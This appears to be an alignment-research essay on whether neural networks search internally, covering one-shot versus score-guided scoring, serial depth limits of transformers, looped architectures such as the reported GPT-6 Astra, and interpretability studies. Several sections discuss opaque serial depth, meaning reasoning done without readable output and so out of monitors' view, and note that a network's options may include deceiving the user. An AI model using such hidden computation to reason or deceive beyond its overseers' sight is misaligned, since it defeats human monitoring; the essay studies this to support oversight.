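The main argument for the higher threshold is based on NicholasKees and janus's finding that the standard examples of search use iterative refinement. Monte Carlo tree search and A* are clear cases of search, and both refine iteratively. A process that scores every candidate once does not, so it seems reasonable to conclude that it is at most a borderline case.

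However, the familiar search algorithms may iterate because of the problems people designed them for. Engineers use A* and Monte Carlo tree search when there are too many options to check every one. When there are only 30, they check all 30, a method too simple to become a famous algorithm. The famous algorithms would therefore iterate even if search didn't require it.

People also disagree about whether processes that do iterate count as search. Evolution and gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains most networks, both use feedback over many rounds, but not everyone counts either as search. People who don't call evolution search must require something other than repeated feedback.

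Human search fits the pattern of generating, scoring and refining less well than these algorithms do. Someone planning a trip to another continent usually decides early to get to an airport and take a flight, whatever the exact destination. This rules out most possible plans before the traveller has compared any. Skilled chess players similarly remember groups of pieces as single units, which helps them recall positions from real games but not randomly arranged boards. NicholasKees and janus think a search could make much of its progress by describing the problem in a way that leaves fewer possibilities to consider.

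Suppose such a description reduces 1,024 options to 8. Choosing one of 1,024 takes ten bits of optimization, and the description provides seven of them before any scoring begins. The number of rounds then affects only how the system chooses among the remaining 8, which takes the last three bits. A network with a very good internal description of chess might need one round where a cruder program needs many, but it would be odd to conclude that only the cruder program was searching.

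### Candidates that have to come from somewhere

A better argument for the higher threshold is that a system scoring a fixed list can't return anything better than the best item on it. The difficult part is therefore producing good candidates, which happens without any feedback.

A lock with ten dials shows the difference. Each dial has ten digits, so there are ten billion settings. Suppose that after each attempt, the person opening the lock learns how many dials are correct. They can start from any setting and turn one dial until the score shows that its digit is right, then move to the next. This takes at most nine new settings per dial, or 91 attempts including the first.

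Now suppose they have to choose all 91 settings in advance. They could write down the starting setting and, for each dial, the nine settings that change only that dial. A random starting setting has one correct dial on average, and each of the others can have at most one more, so the best of the 91 will usually have about eight dials wrong.

The 91 scores nevertheless contain enough information to open the lock. For each dial, either one of the nine changes raised the score, which shows the right digit, or none did, which means the starting digit was right. A person who reads all the scores together can combine the ten right digits into a setting that was not among the 91. By the definitions used here, this is score-guided expansion, because the scores determined a new candidate. It overcomes the limits of the original list even though all the evaluation happened in one round.

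The argument is weaker when the list already contains every option, as it does for a network that scores all 30 legal moves, because there are no better candidates to find. Expansion that ignores scores can also reach candidates that were missing at the start. Breadth-first search from any setting of the lock, changing one dial at a time, would eventually reach the right setting, though it might have to go through billions of others first.

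A one-shot system can also make its list longer. If one generated answer in 1,000 is good and the answers are independent, a list of 1,000 contains a good one about 63% of the time, and a list of 4,600 does so about 99% of the time. This is how best-of-$n$ sampling turns extra computation into better answers, as long as good candidates are not too rare. If only one in ten billion is good, as with the lock, making the list long enough is impractical, and a system needs either partial credit to build on or a better generator.

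The argument gives no reason to require more than one round of scoring for choosing among legal moves. But the two kinds of system do differ in what they can find when the task is to write a proof or a long plan, where good candidates are rare and often contain parts that are useful on their own. Since a system can search badly, this difference in ability doesn't show that the less capable system isn't searching.

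### Stored knowledge and computation

People also value search because it lets a system work out an answer that it would otherwise have to store. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. A list of every turn through a long, complicated maze is long, while a program that can find a path through any maze is fairly short. If training favours short programs strongly enough, it might produce a general path-finder even when it has only used one maze. NicholasKees and janus give a similar example from chess. A network could run a program that looks ahead instead of memorizing a book of openings. The program would be much shorter than the book and might arrive at the same moves.

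Some people turn this into a criterion for search. They reason that a network that recognizes patterns improves by storing more of them, whereas a network that runs a search algorithm needs much less stored knowledge. If training moves a network from patterns towards search, at some point it should start to discard patterns and replace them with a general procedure. A network that scores 30 moves once would probably not have reached this point, because everything it knows about chess is in its scoring function, which it applies only once to each move.

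Others doubt that there is such a turning point. Chess programs can be arranged in a row, with a table that lists the right move for every position at one end and a brute-force tree search that uses only the rules at the other. The amount of stored knowledge starts to fall with the first step away from the table, and search doesn't begin at any particular place in the row. Strong networks are probably somewhere in the middle, and there is no reason to expect training to move a network from one end to the other.

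Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* draws a similar distinction. A direct optimizer works out the best option, at least approximately, while it is running. An amortised optimizer runs a fixed function that it learned earlier. A forum post summarizing this taxonomy treats the two as ends of a spectrum and classes humans as a mixture. The network that scores 30 moves is also a mixture, because it scores the moves with a learned function but picks the best one when it runs.

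The amount of stored knowledge is a poor guide to the number of rounds. To factor 8,051, a program can divide it by every whole number from 2 to 89 simultaneously and keep the one that leaves no remainder, which is 83. This single round of computation replaces a stored table of factors, and the same method works for larger numbers with more divisions. This works because checking whether a number is a factor is much easier than knowing the factors beforehand.

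An algorithm can also meet the higher threshold while relying almost entirely on stored knowledge. Suppose A* has a learned estimate of the distance to the goal that is exactly right everywhere. Scores then guide every step, but the algorithm goes straight to the goal and mostly uses what the estimate already contains. Counting rounds therefore doesn't measure how much a network replaces knowledge with computation. One more direct test is to check how well the network handles problems unlike those in its training.

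### Steps that depend on earlier steps

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, come closest to writing the higher threshold into a definition. They want researchers to judge language models by how they reach an answer as well as by whether it is right, and they define reasoning as a kind of search. In their formal version, a system starts from an input $x$ and passes through a series of states:

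$$s_1 = f_1(x), \quad s_2 = f_2(s_1), \quad \dots, \quad s_k = f_k(s_{k-1}).$$

At each step, the system chooses the function $f_t$ based on the previous state. It stops at the first state that passes a goal test, $H(x, s_k) = 1$. A process with several steps counts as search only if the intermediate states determine both which step comes next and when to stop.

They trace the idea to John Locke, for whom reasoning begins when the mind can't see how two ideas are related by comparing them directly and has to look for others that connect them. They call the simpler ability to rely on learned associations "comprehension". In one of their examples, the question is where Sammy might go if he wanted to be where the people were, with five options. This doesn't test reasoning as they define it, because a strong association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to get the answer. A network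 that scored the five options once by association would be doing comprehension.

Their example of a question that does require search asks for the flaw in an argument about preschool education, and it also comes with four options to choose from. They maintain that answering it means searching over plausible interpretations. That is a reasonable guess about how people answer it, but we can't tell from the question how a model does. A model could score the four options once, and whether that works depends on what it has learned. As with chess moves, we would need evidence about the process to know which pattern a system follows.

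The definition's boundary also differs from the one between one-shot scoring and score-guided expansion. When the engineer looks for the faulty version with one test per round, each test depends on earlier results, but there are always ten tests. Because the stopping time doesn't depend on the intermediate states, this binary search would not strictly count as search. Breadth-first search that halts when it reaches a goal would count, although no scores influence what it expands. Which states it visits next depends on the states it has already reached, and how long it runs depends on where the goal is.

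Nwadike and colleagues require a variable length because harder problems can need more steps, so a procedure with a fixed number of steps will fail on some of them. This requirement is sensible for a general problem-solver, and it suits a proposal about how to test language models that write out their reasoning. It is much less useful for deciding what happens in one forward pass. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the definition rules out search in its full sense whatever the network computes. A network could still score some moves, use the scores to choose which replies to examine, and score those, all within its fixed layers. Researchers would want to know if it did, and calling everything in a single pass comprehension would not distinguish such a network from one that scores moves only once.

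### Degrees, other meanings, and doubts about the concept

Defenders of the lower threshold sometimes object that a line between one round and two is arbitrary, because a system that had scored 1,000 candidates without searching would begin to search as soon as it scored one neighbour of the best. This objection is only partly fair. A second round lets scores influence which candidates the system considers, which is impossible with one round, while a third only adds more of the same. The second round can also matter a great deal in practice, as when it cuts the engineer's 1,023 tests to 62. But the 1,001st candidate will rarely change the choice, so a threshold based on it would give great importance to something that hardly affects what the system does, even if it is a difference in kind.

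One response is to replace the yes-or-no question with measurements of how many candidates a network represents, how many rounds of scoring it performs, how strongly early scores affect later candidates, and how much worse it chooses when researchers disrupt each part. Someone who studies a chess network can then claim to have found a particular structure in it without deciding whether the whole network "reasons" or "recognizes patterns", since it may do both.

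These measurements don't combine into a single scale. Suppose one network scores 1,000 plans once, while another scores three plans and then two variations on the best. The first does about ten bits of selection and the second a little over two, but only the second uses scores to guide expansion. Neither is simply "more of a search" than the other. Some arguments also need a definite answer to whether a network searches. For example, a researcher who believes that searching networks keep pursuing their objectives in unfamiliar situations has to specify which of these properties produces that behaviour.

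Some alignment researchers use "search" to mean a general search process, which takes a description of a problem, from a broad class of problems, and returns a solution. Listing options and scoring them is one way to do this, but an inefficient one. Skilled problem-solvers spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities. NicholasKees and janus call this general-purpose search and consider it the most concerning kind. They expect such a system to simplify problems as it works on them, and to take its target as an input rather than have one built in.

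This standard depends on the range of problems a system can take on, not on how many rounds of scoring it runs. A network that can only score chess moves by their chances of winning is too specialized to qualify, even if it scores them over several rounds. A one-shot scorer that takes the goal as an input, like some of the networks in DeepXube, comes a little closer, because a user can give it a new goal without retraining it. A system that could take on almost any problem would qualify even if it scored very few candidates.

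The general sense is also problematic because it can include methods that don't consider options at all. Gaussian elimination solves systems of linear equations by adding and subtracting multiples of the equations. It handles a wide class of problems and never evaluates a possible solution. Calling it search seems strange, and people who prefer a narrower sense use it as a counterexample. People who prefer the general sense can answer that linear systems are too narrow a class, but then they have to explain how broad a class needs to be, which is no easier than explaining how many rounds a search needs.

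Some researchers doubt that it is worth looking for search in networks, because the word has so many meanings. A system can search over actions, outcomes, or points in between, such as the narrow passages of a maze. It can consider options one at a time or in groups, and it can produce new ones by altering, combining or discarding old ones. A definition that covers all of this gives an experimenter almost no idea what to look for. A narrower definition is easier to test, but it may leave out the method the network uses. Training might also produce a collection of rules of thumb that approximates a search without following any algorithm a person would recognize, and those rules need not share one consistent objective.

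These sceptics suggest looking instead for the parts of search, such as representing, scoring, comparing or discarding options. Each part has a tighter definition than search as a whole, and finding one would give researchers a place to start looking for the others. It might also reveal that the network's options include a dangerous one, such as deceiving the user, even if nobody could work out how the network chose between them. But the parts can be hard to tell apart. If a network replaces two similar plans with one, it may have merged them, or altered one and discarded the other, and its later activations could look the same in both cases.

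## How many serial steps a forward pass allows

A transformer can search step by step within one forward pass, because later layers can use the scores that earlier ones computed. Its fixed number of layers only limits how many rounds of scoring fit into a pass, and that limit can be well above one. Nwadike and colleagues come close to ruling out such a search when they write that there is "no notion of sequential 'steps' within a single forward pass".

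A chess network could, for example, spread a short search across the layers of a single forward pass. Layers 1 to 8 score the 30 legal moves. An attention head in layer 9 fetches the description of the highest-scoring move, and layers 10 to 16 generate and score the opponent's replies to it. A head in layer 17 then fetches the strongest reply, and so on. This would be score-guided expansion because the same fixed weights in layers 10 to 16 would have generated replies to a different move if that move had scored highest at layer 8.

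Nwadike and colleagues also doubt that one pass can pick a different operation at each step or stop when it reaches the goal. A network can partly do both. It can run several operations in parallel and keep only one result. It can also stop early in effect, because an answer written into the residual stream stays there unless a later layer changes it. The network might solve an easy position after three rounds and a hard one after twelve, although the hardware runs every layer in both cases. Their argument holds for problems that need more steps than the layers can supply.

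### A budget of layers

Suppose a network has 100 layers and each round of search takes eight. Two layers might generate new candidates, four might evaluate them, one might compare the scores, and one might retrieve the best candidate for the next round. The network then has room for 12 rounds. If it also needs ten layers to process the input and ten to prepare the output, it has room for only ten rounds.

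The eight layers are an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Layers in the network | Rounds at 4 layers each | Rounds at 8 layers each | Rounds at 20 layers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 25 | 12 | 5 |
| 200 | 50 | 25 | 10 |

A careful evaluation probably takes more layers than a crude one, so a network that evaluates its candidates carefully can fit fewer rounds into a forward pass. If each round takes 20 layers, a 26-layer network can score its candidates only once.

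Twelve rounds are enough for a useful search. By following one move per round, the chess network could look 12 half-moves ahead along a single line. With one test per round, an engineer could find the faulty version among 4,096. However, a program that scores 1,000 positions one at a time, choosing each using all the earlier scores, would not fit in 12 rounds. To score that many, the network would have to score about 84 positions per round, choosing all 84 before any of them is scored.

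### Why an unrolled search is hard to learn

A transformer layer uses the same weights at every position in the sequence, but different layers have different weights. If a chess network represents its 30 moves at 30 different positions, one evaluator in layers 3 to 6 can score them all. The network can't reuse that evaluator to score a reply at layer 12. It needs another one in the later layers, which training has to produce separately. Scoring more candidates in the same round therefore takes few or no extra weights, but every extra round needs its own copy of the generator and the evaluator.

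If a generator and an evaluator together take 100 million weights, twelve unrolled rounds take 1.2 billion. A network that scored its moves only once could use all of those weights for a single evaluator, which might judge positions so well that looking ahead would add little. "Risks from Learned Optimization" presents a toy model in which $f(x)$ is the training effort needed to build a network that searches. Unrolling makes $f(x)$ grow with the number of rounds.

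Training also has to produce the copies in a workable order. An evaluator for the seventh round is useless until the first six rounds supply it with sensible candidates, so at first it gets little training signal. This obstacle is weaker than it sounds, because a network with one round may improve its play by adding a crude second one, and training could extend the search gradually.

*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on whether training spreads a serial procedure across layers when it can. The researchers trained transformers to simulate simple machines that move from state to state as they read symbols. One machine adds each number it reads to a running total and keeps only the remainder after division by 7. The transformer had to give the final state after 15 to 25 symbols.

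Networks failed when trained only on the final answers but succeeded when they wrote out every intermediate state. In a third method, the researchers first trained a network to write out the states, then removed these from the training data one at a time until the network had to answer directly. At this final stage, four-layer networks often reached more than 95% accuracy, and in some runs a single layer was enough. There were far more steps than layers, so the networks can't have used one layer per step.

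For the machine that counts in sevens, Tsilivis and colleagues also varied the network's shape while keeping the total number of weights roughly constant. Making it wider helped more than making it deeper. Networks with 25 layers, enough for one per step, did poorly. The researchers suggest that training packs the intermediate steps side by side across the network's width.

Counting in sevens has a shortcut, because a network can add all 25 numbers at once and take the remainder at the end. Tsilivis and colleagues cite earlier work showing that every machine of this kind has a shortcut whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But the known general construction needs a width that grows with the square of the number of states. For a search, the state would include the candidates found so far and their scores, so the number of states would be enormous. The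 experiment involved no candidates or scores, so it doesn't show that training could compress a score-guided search in the same way. The total number of weights was fixed, so the 25-layer networks were narrow, which may be why they did poorly.

The result still matters for networks trained to imitate a search program, because they may learn to produce the program's answers without going through its steps. But when Tsilivis and colleagues changed the distribution of the input numbers, the networks that answered immediately failed far more often than those that wrote out each state.

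### Problems that outgrow a fixed number of layers

Complexity theorists group problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input length, $n$. One such class, TC⁰, contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of simple gates, including threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a given number of their inputs are 1. Each gate can have any number of inputs. The number of gates can grow as a fixed power of $n$, but the depth, meaning the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay the same however long the input gets.

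William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers falls within this class if its numbers have at most roughly $\log n$ digits. Each layer mostly multiplies, adds and divides numbers, which threshold circuits can do in constant depth, even when adding $n$ numbers. Stacking 100 layers makes the circuit 100 times as deep, but the depth doesn't grow with the input. The exact result depends on how one models the arithmetic. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) note that some assumptions give a constant depth and others a depth proportional to $\log n$.

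Picking the best of $n$ scores is in TC⁰, because a circuit can compare every pair of scores simultaneously. One-shot scoring is therefore in TC⁰ if the evaluation is too. A search with 12 rounds is also in TC⁰ under the same condition, because 12 times a constant is still a constant. TC⁰ separates a fixed number of steps from a number that has to grow with the problem, but it does not separate one round from several.

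Planning under uncertainty is probably outside the class. In a Markov decision process, an agent moves between states. Each action $a$ in state $s$ earns a reward $r(s,a)$ and leads to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The most that the agent can expect to earn with $t$ steps left is

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t-1}(s') \Big].$$

The standard method starts with $V_0$ and computes $V_1$, $V_2$ and so on, each from the one before, so planning 1,000 steps ahead takes 1,000 sequential steps of computation. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this planning problem is P-complete, so if circuits of small depth could solve it, circuits of small depth could solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists think that is impossible.

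They also showed that the problem becomes easy to solve in parallel if every action has only one possible outcome. A program can then find the best path between every pair of states for both halves of the plan at the same time, and join the halves. When outcomes are uncertain, the best actions in the first half depend on the values of the possible end points, which the program can compute only by solving the second half first.

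John Reif proved a similar result in 1985 for ordered depth-first search, which explores a graph by always taking the first edge that leads to a new node and turning back at dead ends. He showed that determining whether the search reaches one node before another is P-complete, because each move depends on all the nodes already visited. Finding out which nodes the search can reach at all is much easier to do in parallel.

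Depth-first search expands nodes without using scores, but computing the order in which it visits them still seems to require a long chain of steps. So whether a problem needs many serial steps is a separate question from whether scores guide the search.

Nobody has proved that P-complete problems need deep circuits, or even that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. These complexity results also concern the hardest cases and inputs of unlimited length, so we can't use them to determine whether 100 layers are enough to play well on a 64-square chessboard.

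For inputs of a fixed size, width can in principle replace depth. Four bits can record what stands on each of a chessboard's 64 squares, so 256 bits describe the position of every piece. A table with $2^{256}$ entries (about $10^{77}$) could list a move for every arrangement, and a circuit could check all the entries in parallel. A smaller network could score every sequence of 12 moves instead of searching for 12 rounds, but with 30 options at each turn there are about $5 \times 10^{17}$ sequences. This is why the theory limits the number of gates to a power of the input size $n$. In practice, depth matters because a network wide enough to replace it would be too large to build.

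Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, apply these ideas to search. In a breadth-first search, the states at one level don't depend on one another, so a wide network can evaluate them together. To backtrack, a network has to remember which branches it left unfinished and return to the latest one first. The researchers derive a minimum error rate for search trees that are too deep for the number of layers, and they argue that adding width can't remove it. But they assume that the number of layers limits how deep a tree one pass can handle, so the derivation isn't evidence for that limit.

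They also trained 54 transformers to write out searches token by token on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. On depth-first problems, doubling the width without adding layers changed the best accuracy by less than one percentage point. Among the medium and large networks that labelled each token with its absolute position, deep ones always beat wide ones, by up to 11.25 points. With relative positions, the gap shrank to under one point. The advantage of extra layers in this experiment therefore depended mostly on how the network represented positions, which a simple limit on serial steps would not explain.

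### Counting the steps in existing models

Counting layers is a rough way to measure serial depth, because people disagree about what counts as a layer, and one layer can contain a longer chain of operations than another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah instead rewrite the network as a circuit and measure the circuit's depth. Each gate in the circuit either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function to one number.

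In the smallest example, a network takes one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four units, and outputs one number. The first hidden layer has a depth of 2 because it needs one multiplication and one activation function. The second has a depth of 4 because each unit multiplies four numbers by weights, adds the results in two stages, and applies the activation function. The output adds 3 more steps, one for multiplication and two for addition. The total depth is 9, although most engineers would describe the network as having two or three layers.

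Brown-Cohen and colleagues study how much reasoning a language model can do without writing anything down. They call the longest chain of computation between readable outputs the model's opaque serial depth. For an ordinary language model, this is the depth of one forward pass. They calculated upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models, each at the longest text it accepts.

| Model | Parameters | Upper bound on serial steps |
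|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Parameter count can be a poor predictor of depth in other designs too. The same researchers' automatic calculator, which overestimates Gemma's depth by about 28%, gives only 4,096 steps for a model with 91 billion parameters. That model has 28 layers and uses only a few of each layer's many MLPs for each token.

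Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), researchers from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, count somewhat differently in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can often replace several. By their count, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half the earlier figure for the same model. Such figures are useful for comparing models under the same rules but mean little in isolation.

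For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big).$$

If a network has 100 layers, uses vectors of 16,384 numbers and reads a text of about a million tokens, each layer has a depth of $4 \times 14 + 20 + 17 = 93$ elementary steps, and the whole network has a depth of 9,300. The network can search for far fewer rounds than that, because most of the steps are stages in adding up long lists of numbers. Adding 16,384 numbers in pairs takes 14 stages, none of which evaluates a candidate. If a round of search takes eight layers, it uses 744 elementary steps, and the network has room for only 12 rounds.

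Some steps have even less to do with search. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, rescales small tables of 16 numbers by repeating the same operation many times. These calculations add about 12,200 steps to its depth, although they use no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their measure because the calculations could not carry out dangerous reasoning.

The figures are also upper bounds, since a shallower circuit might compute the same function. A network can have room for 12 rounds without using it. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, enough for three rounds at eight layers each, but this doesn't show that it performs any.

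The limit has risen slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token, so doubling a model's depth takes 16 times as many active parameters. If training computation keeps growing fivefold each year, and developers keep the usual balance between model size and training data, the researchers expect depth to grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. By this estimate, a developer whose model has room for 12 rounds today would have one with room for 24 around 2030. Among open models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that.

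### Ways around the limit

The usual way to get more steps is to let a language model write out its reasoning. Each token starts a new forward pass, so a model with room for 12 rounds per pass has room for 6,000 over 500 tokens. But the chosen token carries little information from the top of one pass to the bottom of the next, at most 18 bits in Gemma 3, which has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. This is enough in theory, according to a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal, cited by Nwadike and colleagues, that an idealized transformer can simulate one step of any computer program per token. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar approach in practice by giving eight language models tasks with tool calls nested eight deep. Handling one level per call raised the models' accuracy from 1–15% to 43–99%.

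Other designs add serial steps without generating extra tokens. A looped transformer, such as the one Jonas Geiping and colleagues described in 2025, runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token, a technique researchers call recurrent depth. If the 100-layer network ran its first ten and last ten layers once and the middle 80 four times, the middle layers would provide 40 rounds of eight layers each instead of ten rounds.

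Looping also makes an unrolled search much easier to learn. An eight-layer loop could reuse one generator and one evaluator in every round, so extra rounds would take more computation but no more weights. Each improvement to the evaluator would improve every round. Some looped models can also vary how many times the loop repeats, which gives them the variable stopping time that Nwadike and colleagues consider essential for search.

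However, a looped network isn't necessarily deep. Sheffield and colleagues point out that replacing a 120-layer model with one that runs 60 layers twice would leave the depth about the same. Networks that process text recurrently don't always have a long chain of dependent steps either. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, usually updates a hidden state one token at a time, but the same result can be computed mostly in parallel, so Mamba's depth is only moderately higher than a comparable transformer's.

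The serial depth rises much further if hidden information can pass from the top of the network at one token to the bottom at the next. One version of the looped design does this by letting repetitions share their stored keys and values. The first repetition at a new token can then read what the last repetition stored at an earlier token, so the chain of serial steps gets longer with every token.

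In the full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2026, a vector passes from one forward pass to the next alongside the text. Sheffield and colleagues explain that such a network can keep building on this hidden state throughout a whole text. If $D$ is the length of the vectors and $T$ the number of tokens, an ordinary transformer's opaque depth grows as $L(\log T + \log D)$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that with $T_{\text{cot}}$ steps of hidden reasoning, it can grow as

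$$L\,T_{\text{cot}}\,(\log T + \log D).$$

A thousand such steps would raise the limit from 12 rounds to 12,000, and each step would pass on thousands of numbers instead of one token. The number of layers would no longer limit the length of a search much, but the network would still have to learn to use the extra steps for searching.

In September 2026, this became a question about a model in public use, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model would also make it reveal less of its "thinking". Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, identified the technique as recurrent depth and stated as fact that OpenAI uses it in part of the model. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's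 reasoning legible. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, was more cautious and wrote of "architecture rumors", and Sheffield and colleagues say only that some reporting suggests a looped transformer.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said publicly that the computation graph of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" in depth, as quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* If so, Astra can't be passing hidden state from token to token over long texts, since that would make the graph hundreds or thousands of times deeper. The statement is compatible with a modest amount of looping or none.

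Pachocki's statement is hard to convert into a number of rounds because OpenAI hasn't published how many layers GPT-4 has. If GPT-4 had 120 layers and each round took eight, the limit would be 15 rounds for GPT-4 and at most 30 for Astra. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that Astra's immediate predecessors were somewhat shallower than GPT-4, which would make Astra two or three times as deep as they were. They also note that Astra's written reasoning is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier OpenAI models. Greater depth could be one reason, but the cause is unclear.

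Pachocki's assurance is about how many serial steps fit into a forward pass. If the reports of looping are right, Astra may also be able to learn to use those steps for search more easily than GPT-4 could, because its repeated layers could apply the same generator and evaluator more than once. A looped model could have this advantage even if it were no deeper than GPT-4.

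## Whether language models score several candidates at once

In a literal sense, every language model scores many candidates at the end of each forward pass. Its last step compares the final vector at the current position, $h$, with a stored vector $w_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The result is that token's score:

$$s_v = w_v \cdot h.$$

Under the lower threshold, every language model would count as a searcher because it scores tokens and picks one, the same uninteresting reason an image classifier would count. A model trained on ordinary text also scores tokens by how likely they are to come next, not how good they would be, so the scores are closer to those of DeepXube's policies than to those of DeepXube's all-at-once scorers.

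A more informative question is whether a model scores several larger options, such as answers to a question or words that could end a line of verse, before it reaches the output. How easily a transformer can do this depends on where it holds the candidates.

### Candidates that appear in the text

Language models can score several candidates at once most easily when the prompt lists them. Each candidate then has its own token positions, so a single evaluator can score them all, just as one can score chess moves held at separate positions.

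In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a case like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They gave the model a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. They broke the model's activations down into features, which are directions that each tend to be active for one recognizable concept, and traced which features led to the answer "B".

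A "correct answer" feature was active on the tokens of 1945, which was option B. At the final position, where the model answers, a fairly small set of attention heads attends more to positions with this feature, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. These heads carry the information that the option is "B" to the final position. To test this account, the researchers weakened the feature on the tokens of option B and strengthened it on those of A or C, which changed the model's answer.

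Attention is a convenient way to compare scores, because a head's weights always add up to one. If $s_j$ is the head's raw score for option $j$, the weight on that option is

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

Suppose the three options have raw scores of 1, 4 and 1. If we ignore the other tokens, the second option gets 91% of the weight and the others get less than 5% each. Raising one option's score lowers the weight on the rest, so the head can score and select in a single layer. However, Kamath and colleagues caution that their method explains the raw scores and doesn't directly explain how positions compete for attention.

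The evidence fits one-shot scoring well, but the model might instead recall 1945 from the question and then match the options against it. The researchers couldn't rule this out because they could trace the "correct answer" feature only part of the way back, to features for 1945 and for the end of the war.

Another of their experiments makes separate evaluation more plausible. They asked Haiku whether the color of a banana is yellow, and found that one set of attention heads responds when the color and the fruit fit together and another when they clash. They had expected Haiku to work out "yellow" and compare it with the color in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did. The same heads also seem to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Haiku therefore seems able to check a stated answer without first producing its own, an ability that an evaluator of listed candidates would need.

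None of this involves expansion, because the prompt fixes the three years and scoring them doesn't add another. A language model's attention heads use information only from the current and earlier tokens, so the score for 1776 can't depend on the options after it. The score for 1865 could in principle depend on the earlier options, but the list would stay the same, so the process still wouldn't meet the higher threshold.

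### Candidates that share a position

Often the candidates are not in the text. A model about to write a sentence may have several continuations available, but only one new position at which to score them. Each layer runs once at that position, on one vector, so the model can't pass a second candidate through the same weights. To score all the candidates in parallel there, it needs a separate copy of the evaluator for each.

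Suppose an evaluator takes 10 million weights. Scoring 30 candidates at 30 positions, one at each, takes only those 10 million, because every position uses the same weights. Scoring all 30 at one position takes 30 copies of the evaluator, or 300 million weights. Training has to produce each copy separately, as it does with the copies that an unrolled search needs in later layers, and this makes other solutions more likely.

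The resources needed to score candidates in parallel depend on how complicated the evaluator is. The output layer has one copy of the evaluator for each candidate token. With vectors of 4,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, like Gemma 3's, it needs about a billion weights. This is practical for a large model because each copy is a single stored vector and the vocabulary never changes. A plan that the model has just composed has no stored vector, and checking it may take several layers.

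Copies can also share some of their computation. For example, a chess network could compute king safety once and feed the result to 30 small evaluators. A looped transformer could avoid copying by scoring a different candidate on each pass through the same layers, but this would leave fewer serial steps for rounds after the first.

The model might also evaluate candidates at spare token positions. Many tokens in a prompt, such as punctuation or the routine wording of an instruction, need little computation of their own. A model could place one candidate at each of these positions and run the same evaluator on every candidate. It would first have to learn which candidate goes where, in a way that works for prompts with different numbers of spare positions.

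### Picking the largest of several values

An early experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo tested how much these arrangements matter. The models saw a list of pairs, each with an index and some digits, and had to name the pair with the highest value. A pair's value was the digit at its index, counting from 0.

| Pair | Index | Digits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 |
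| C | 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 3 |

The right answer is C. The prompt showed only the index and the digits, so the model had to compute the values itself.

In one setting, the model could write out its reasoning before answering. In another, it had to answer with a single letter, but the instructions came before the list, so it could find each pair's value at that pair's own tokens. In the last setting, the instructions came after the list. The model processed the pairs without any indication of which digits to look up, so it had to do nearly all the work in the few positions after the list.

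Both models did best when they could write out their reasoning. GPT-3.5-turbo failed whenever it had to answer immediately. Neither model could do the task when the instructions came last, but GPT-4-turbo did substantially better when they came first.

The copying argument predicts this pattern, but there is a simpler explanation. The experimenter also showed the models a single pair and asked for its value, with the instructions last. GPT-4-turbo did nearly as badly at this as at choosing among several pairs, and did worse than GPT-3.5-turbo for no clear reason. A model that can't recall one value will fail to compare three, whether or not it can hold three candidates at once. The experiment took only a day, and the experimenter hadn't tuned the prompts.

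GPT-4-turbo's success when the instructions came first doesn't show how it did the task either. It could have scored every pair separately and compared the values at the end, or carried the best value so far from each pair to the next. The list is fixed in both cases, so even perfect performance would not show score-guided expansion.

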